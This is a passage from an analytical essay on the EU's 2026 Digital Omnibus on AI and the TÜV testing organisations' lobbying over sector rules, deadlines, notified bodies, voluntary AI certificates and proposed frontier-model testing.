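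Third, the signatories argued that uniform rules would make Europe more competitive. They said a patchwork of rules would slow innovation and burden start-ups in particular, while a single European standard could become influential worldwide and help companies with global supply chains. They offered no evidence for this, and the prediction is hard to test. In April, the TÜV-Verband made the more concrete argument that companies might send fewer experts to the committees that write AI standards if the Act no longer applied to their products, which would make uniform standards harder to develop.

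The signatories did not oppose all simplification. They proposed clear guidelines on how the AI Act and the product laws fit together, implicitly admitting that the overlap was a problem. The Commission was already planning such guidelines for the Machinery Regulation. The letter contains no objection to the new deadlines.

DEKRA competes with the TÜV companies but worked closely with them on this issue. In June it added an entry to the lobby register, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), with the same title as the TÜV-Verband's entry and largely the same aims. The other signatories supported the campaign from outside the testing business, as the consumer organisations had in 2025.

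### The industry case for sector rules

Industry's main complaint was double regulation. A machine manufacturer must already assess the risks of its product, document the design and, for some machines, call in a notified body. The AI Act subjects the same product to further requirements for risk management, documentation and quality management. Even if the two sets of rules never contradict each other, the manufacturer has to work out where they overlap.

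Supporters of sector rules also argue that existing product safety law already covers most of what is needed. A machine has to be safe whether software or a mechanical switch controls it, and the authorities for machinery know the typical accidents. These supporters want the EU to add any missing AI rules to machinery law, in terms that engineers already use. This is reasonable if the additions arrive promptly. Otherwise, manufacturers are freed from double regulation while the AI-specific risks remain unregulated.

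The industry associations also objected that the Commission had combined the new timetable with other changes in one proposal. For BDI, Khubbeeva and Pühl (2026) called for a separate decision on the timetable because the normal legislative procedure is slow, and warned that without changes the omnibus could make the rules more complex. DIGITALEUROPE, the European digital industry's association, asked Parliament and Council in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) to settle the dates first and only then examine whether the Act works in practice. Unless the omnibus became law before 2 August 2026, the first obligations would start on the original date, so companies had to prepare for a deadline that would probably be postponed.

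Separating the question of dates from the question of sector rules might even have suited the TÜV-Verband for a time, because a law that changed only the dates would have left machines and toys in Section A. But DIGITALEUROPE wanted the pause to reopen the content of the Act without time pressure, so the dispute over sector rules would probably have returned.

### One robot under both approaches

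Suppose a factory robot has a camera system that stops its arm when a worker comes too close. The system uses machine learning and continues to adapt in use. The new Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess such a safety function, whatever happens to the AI Act.

If machines stay in Section A, the notified body would check the robot against machinery law and the AI requirements in a single assessment. It would check whether the arm stops reliably and whether the training images were suitable, for example whether they showed workers in dark clothing or poor light. The manufacturer would have to provide logging and human oversight, and under the Commission's proposal the notified body would also audit the manufacturer's quality management system. These requirements would apply from August 2028 at the latest.

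If machines move to Section B, a notified body will still test the robot, but only against machinery law until the EU adds AI rules to it. BDI's approach would give the manufacturer one main law and one set of documents. A good tester would probably ask about the training images anyway, since a system that overlooks people in dark clothing is unsafe. But the manufacturer would not have to meet the AI Act's requirements on data, transparency and oversight, and testers could differ in what they asked for. If TÜV AI.Lab's estimate is right, this situation would last into the 2030s. Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026) reports that in May 2026 negotiators chose a version of the sectoral route for machinery, with AI rules to follow in delegated acts.

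An independent body examines this robot under both approaches, so the disagreement is about what it has to check. Under product law alone, TÜV companies would still be hired to examine the robot but would check less. The disagreement matters more for a talking toy. According to the signatories of the open letter, a notified body that examined one under toy law alone would have no specific AI requirements to apply. A toy that listens to children also raises concerns beyond physical safety, and the AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well.

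### Did the TÜV-Verband change its position on delay?

Chancellor Friedrich Merz called for easier European rules on industrial AI when he opened the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair, in April 2026, as heise online's *Chancellor Merz* reports. As the fair began, the TÜV-Verband warned of a regulatory vacuum if the Act no longer covered high-risk products.

According to Kloepfel Consulting's *Implement AI Act swiftly* (2026), the association also called for swift implementation of the Act "according to the European Commission's proposal". This phrase is too ambiguous to prove that the association had changed its position and accepted the postponement. Read literally, it implies acceptance, because the Commission's proposal at that point was the omnibus, which delayed the obligations but kept machines and toys in Section A. However, the wording comes from a consultancy's English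 summary of the press release and may not be the association's own. Kloepfel Consulting also writes that the association wanted to maintain the Act's "original, uniform approach", and does not mention the postponement.

Better evidence comes from early May, after negotiators had reached a deal on the omnibus. The news site datensicherheit.de reported in *Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘Sektor-Exit’* (2026) that the TÜV-Verband saw the longer deadlines as a positive part of the deal but considered the deal as a whole a mixed result. The association had therefore accepted a delay by then at the latest.

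It is less clear whether this was a reversal, because in its documented statements of 2025 the association had asked for prompt implementation but had not explicitly rejected a postponement. Its emphasis had certainly shifted from applying the Act quickly to keeping products within it. A likely reason is that a delay with a final date harms testers less than losing the AI requirements for whole product groups, and gives them time to obtain their own designations. Accepting the delay still meant some loss of safety, because under the Commission's text a manufacturer that first sold its robot before the new start date could keep selling the same model without ever having its AI assessed under the Act.

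## What was adopted in 2026 and what it meant for independent testing

The Digital Omnibus on AI became law in July 2026, days before the first high-risk obligations were due to begin. The TÜV organisations got firm dates, but legislators moved machinery to Section B against their wishes. While the obligations were on hold, the TÜV companies prepared a joint voluntary certificate, and their association called for mandatory tests of the most powerful AI models.

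### From the March amendments to the July publication

Parliament adopted its amendments to the Commission's proposal on 26 March 2026 and sent the file back to the responsible committees, which negotiated with the Council. Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI*, a legal commentary, reports that a deal was expected in late April but that disagreement over the products in Annex I delayed it. According to the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026), the negotiators agreed on 6 May, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed the deal a week later.

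Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a note by the law firm Garrigues. The original start date was 2 August.

BDI and DIGITALEUROPE had wanted the EU to settle the dates separately for this reason, and the April delay suggests they were right about the procedure. By early May even the TÜV-Verband accepted later deadlines, but the dispute over products had held up the postponement, and companies could not be certain of it until days before the old deadline.

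### Dates that no longer depend on the standards

The law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The German text that Parliament approved, *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The Commission had proposed these as the latest possible dates, with a trigger that could have brought them forward. Legislators dropped the trigger, so providers of recruitment software get the full 16 extra months and makers of diagnostic software get the full 12.

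The TÜV-Verband, which had asked for planning certainty since 2024, and the KI Bundesverband, which had complained about the trigger, both got a calendar date. Testing companies can now decide when to hire specialists. But the obligations will start on that date even if CEN and CENELEC have not finished the standards, which industry wanted to avoid in 2025.

An obvious criticism is that the law only provides more time. Legislators justified the postponement by pointing to delays in standards, guidance and national authorities, and a new date does not produce any of these. They did set the Commission some deadlines. It should publish guidelines on applying the AI Act alongside product law by 1 August 2027, and it must publish guidelines on monitoring high-risk systems after sale by 2 September 2027. A provider of recruitment software would then have three months to adapt its monitoring plan.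 If the standards are late again, the Commission can issue common specifications instead. If it does not, companies will ask for another delay with the same arguments.

The delay probably means less biometric testing work for notified bodies, because the standards that let providers avoid using one are more likely to exist in December 2027 than in August 2026.

Legislators also kept the exemption for models already on sale, which gives manufacturers a reason to launch nearly finished products before August 2028.

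### Machinery moves to Section B

The TÜV organisations' clearest defeat was on machinery, because most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* quotes the recital, which calls it "appropriate to move to a sectoral approach" because of the specific nature of the sector and the need for simpler rules.

Even so, the signatories of the March open letter got more than they might have expected. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They are meant to apply from 2 August 2028, the same day as the requirements for products that stayed in Section A. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written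 for the AI Act.

TÜV AI.Lab had estimated that sectoral rules would come in the early 2030s at the earliest. If the Commission meets its deadline, the rules for machinery will come several years sooner. A notified body would then still ask much the same questions about the training images of the factory robot in the earlier example as it would have under the AI Act. The fear of a regulatory vacuum was reasonable in March, when nobody had guaranteed a date. The campaign may have helped to secure one, although nothing in the public record proves it.

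Two risks remain. The Commission could be late, which would leave the machine's AI subject only to ordinary machinery law. The recital's list of rules to carry over also omits the AI Act's provisions on designating notified bodies. Unless the machinery rules fill this gap, a body that tests machines might not have to prove separately that it is competent in AI. TÜV companies would then have one less application to make, but there would be less assurance that the tester understands machine learning.

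### What stays in Section A, and what can still be cut

Toys, medical devices and the other products in Section A remain under the AI Act. However, by 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that identify where a product law already offers equal or better protection. In those cases it can limit the corresponding requirements of the AI Act, provided the overall level of protection does not fall.

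This is a reasonable answer to industry's complaint about double regulation because it removes only duplicate requirements. If the open letter was right that toy law contains no specific AI requirements, little should change for the talking toy, since there would be no equivalent rules to rely on. Medical device law already covers software, so the Commission will have more possible duplicates to argue about. TÜV AI.Lab's comparison of the product laws, which was written to keep products inside the Act, could be useful evidence in that argument.

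The law also narrows the high-risk category. AI in a product often counts as high-risk because it is a safety component, and legislators excluded software that serves only convenience, efficiency, automation or other purposes unrelated to safety. In a lift, software that predicts where passengers will be waiting would normally be excluded, but software that detects someone in the doorway would still count as high-risk because its failure could injure that person. A product that needs a notified body only for reasons unrelated to health or safety, such as radio interference, no longer meets the test for high-risk AI either. Both changes follow the Act's risk-based approach, but they leave notified bodies with fewer AI systems to examine.

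Legislators also made clear that an AI safety component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to hire a notified body. Where a product law lets manufacturers rely on standards instead, they can still do so under the same conditions. This falls far short of the TÜV-Verband's 2023 demand that a notified body examine every high-risk system.

### A second application, but only one

Existing notified bodies may examine AI requirements under their old designations for now, but they have to apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the 2026 law's entry into force, by late January 2028. The TÜV-Verband had wanted to avoid this second application.

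The TÜV-Verband did get some relief. A body designated under several laws in Section A needs to apply only once, and its AI Act designation then covers all of them. A TÜV company that tests lifts, toys and medical devices would otherwise have had to answer the same questions about its AI expertise three times. Legislators largely followed the Commission's proposal on reusing documents and combined applications.

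The deadline leaves about six months before the requirements for Annex I products begin. That is tight if many bodies wait until January 2028 to apply, given how slowly authorities designated notified bodies under the Medical Devices Regulation.

| What the TÜV organisations asked for | What the 2026 law did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A strong role for independent tests of high-risk AI | Added no general duty to use a notified body; kept standards-based alternatives | Lobbyregister; European Parliament and Council |
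| Planning certainty | Fixed the start dates at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | TÜV-Verband statements of 2024 and 2025; European Parliament and Council |
| One set of AI rules for all sectors | Moved machinery to Section B; kept the other Section A products under the Act, with possible exceptions | Open letter of March 2026; European Parliament and Council |
| No second application for existing notified bodies | Required an application within 18 months, but one covers several product laws | TÜV-Verband register entry; European Parliament and Council |
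| Guidelines on how the Act and product laws fit together | Asked the Commission to publish them by 1 August 2027 | Open letter of March 2026; European Parliament and Council |

In May, the TÜV-Verband called the deal a mixed result, and the table broadly supports that. The association's tone was sharper by 21 September, when it urged the EU not to hollow out the AI Act "any further", which implies that it thought the EU had already begun to weaken it.

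### Germany's implementing law

The KI-MIG (*KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz*), a German law that the TÜV-Verband had been calling for since 2024, determines which authorities supervise AI in Germany. It reached its final stage in July 2026, when it passed the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states. This was almost a year after the EU deadline for naming the authorities.

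In October 2025 the TÜV-Verband lobbied mainly for what its members would need as future notified bodies, such as clear criteria for accreditation and designation. Its press release on the Bundesrat decision, *KI-MIG*, instead emphasizes supervision. It welcomes the plan to concentrate AI market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, and calls for capable supervisory structures to be built quickly.

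With a single main authority, companies don't have to find out which office is responsible for their product. This arrangement also brings the TÜV-Verband closer to the consumer organisation vzbv, which in 2025 had asked for a strong public authority. Under the AI Act, no notified body examines a CV-screening tool, so the Bundesnetzagentur may be the only outsider with legal powers to check whether the provider assessed its tool honestly. Testers benefit indirectly, because a provider that expects an inspection has more reason to pay for a voluntary test beforehand.

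The postponement gives the authority until December 2027 to prepare for the first high-risk obligations. To be ready by then, it will need staff and money, which passing the law does not guarantee.

### Voluntary tests before the duties apply

TÜV companies began offering tests before the obligations applied. In October 2025 TÜV Saarland was advertising its own seal, promising that its name guaranteed an independent check. A month later TÜV SÜD introduced an attestation of conformity, a paid service for companies preparing for the Act. The attestation does not replace the legal procedure. TÜV SÜD explained that manufacturers issue the EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking on their own responsibility, once the technical documentation is complete and they have confirmed that the product meets all applicable rules. For companies unsure whether the strict rules cover them, TÜV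 SÜD and TÜV AI.Lab offer a free online tool that gives a first indication of a system's risk class.

Each company sold its own mark, so customers had to work out what each one meant. In September 2026 the TÜV organisations announced a joint programme, developed by TÜV AI.Lab. The TÜV-Verband said at the time that it was testing the programme with pilot partners and that companies could use it from the end of 2026. By 26 November, the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* gave 2027 as the start of regular operation.

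The programme has three certificates, which companies can choose independently of one another. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes them as follows:

- AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category.
- AI Risk Coverage assesses the risks of a particular use and checks, through documents and on-site visits, how the provider limits them.
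- AI Assurance additionally tests selected properties of the system itself, such as how well it copes with unexpected inputs.

A provider of recruitment software could pass AI Risk Coverage by showing that it has a sensible procedure for finding discrimination. An examiner could find out whether the procedure works by giving the software pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. AI Assurance could include such a test, though robustness is the only property Hesse mentions. Customers who see only the name TÜV may not know which of these checks took place, and Hesse rightly points out that a certificate has to show what was examined.

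The pilot's three participants were the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, whose name refers to nursing care. A voluntary certificate lets TÜV companies assess AI used in policing, where the Act gives them no role.

The TÜV-Verband calls the pilot a success, and its lessons are to be used in the final criteria. This suggests the procedure is workable, but does not yet show that certified systems cause less harm. To show that, the TÜV organisations would have to publish how many faults their examiners found that the providers had missed, and even then three pilots would be too few to give a reliable rate.

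The association again supported its case with a Forsa survey, this time of 1,009 people aged 16 and over. Of these, 90% saw risks in AI that nobody can currently assess, and 73% considered voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. Asked whom they would trust most to carry out safety tests, 55% chose independent testing organisations and 6% chose the manufacturers.

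The last result is the most useful, because respondents had to choose between testers. It shows little faith in self-assessment, which the Act prescribes for most high-risk systems. However, 45% did not choose independent testing organisations. The 73% is weaker evidence than it looks, since respondents could call a seal important without giving anything up. Certificate sales from 2027 will be a better measure, because companies will pay for the certificate only if they expect customers to care about it. Weak demand would support the TÜV-Verband's older argument that tests have to be mandatory.

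### Testing frontier models

In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband extended its demand to "frontier models", the most powerful general-purpose AI models, calling for mandatory tests before they may go on sale. The AI Act has never given notified bodies a role in this area. The association's president, Dirk Stenkamp, justified the demand by citing recent safety incidents. The association also wanted more resources for the Commission's AI Office and the AI Safety and Security Institute in Berlin, and wanted international agreements to lead to binding safety rules.

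Under the Act, developers of the most powerful models evaluate the risks themselves, under the Commission's supervision. The TÜV-Verband proposes an outside check before release. Public authorities could do the testing, or independent testing organisations could do it on the state's behalf. The second option would again create work for TÜV companies, but developers would not choose their own tester, whereas providers usually do under the Act.

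*Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a joint white paper by the TÜV-Verband and TÜV AI.Lab, makes similar demands and sensibly acknowledges that testing expertise has to be built up. A company that has inspected lifts for decades knows how a cable fails, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test it against, and its developer may change it within weeks. Someone would also have to decide which results are bad enough to stop a release. Without an agreed answer, a mandatory test could delay models without making them safer, or create false confidence in those that pass.

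The case for testing models before release is that a release is hard to reverse. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, no authority can recall every copy. This argument holds even if TÜV companies don't do the testing, but it depends on international rules, as the association recognises, because a model kept off the European market can still cause harm from elsewhere.

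### The dispute over medical devices

Medical devices stayed in Section A in July 2026, but the Commission had proposed in December 2025 to move them to Section B as well, as part of a separate reform of the medical device regulations. A year later the move was still in dispute.

The diagnostic software would need a notified body either way, and that body would still ask for clinical evidence that the software works. Under the AI Act, it would also have to check whether the training data suit the patients on whom doctors will use the software, whether the system keeps adequate logs and whether a doctor can effectively override it. Supporters of an exemption can argue that a good medical device examiner already looks at much of this. Their case is stronger than it would be for toys, but the signatories of the March letter thought that medical device law also left gaps on AI risks.

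Legislators could follow the machinery compromise by exempting medical devices but requiring equivalent rules to apply from August 2028. Patients would then lose little protection, provided the Commission finished the rules on time. An exemption without a date would create the gap the TÜV organisations warned about. Legislators could instead leave medical devices where they are in the AI Act and let the Commission remove the duplicate requirements one by one, which the July law already obliges it to attempt by August 2027.
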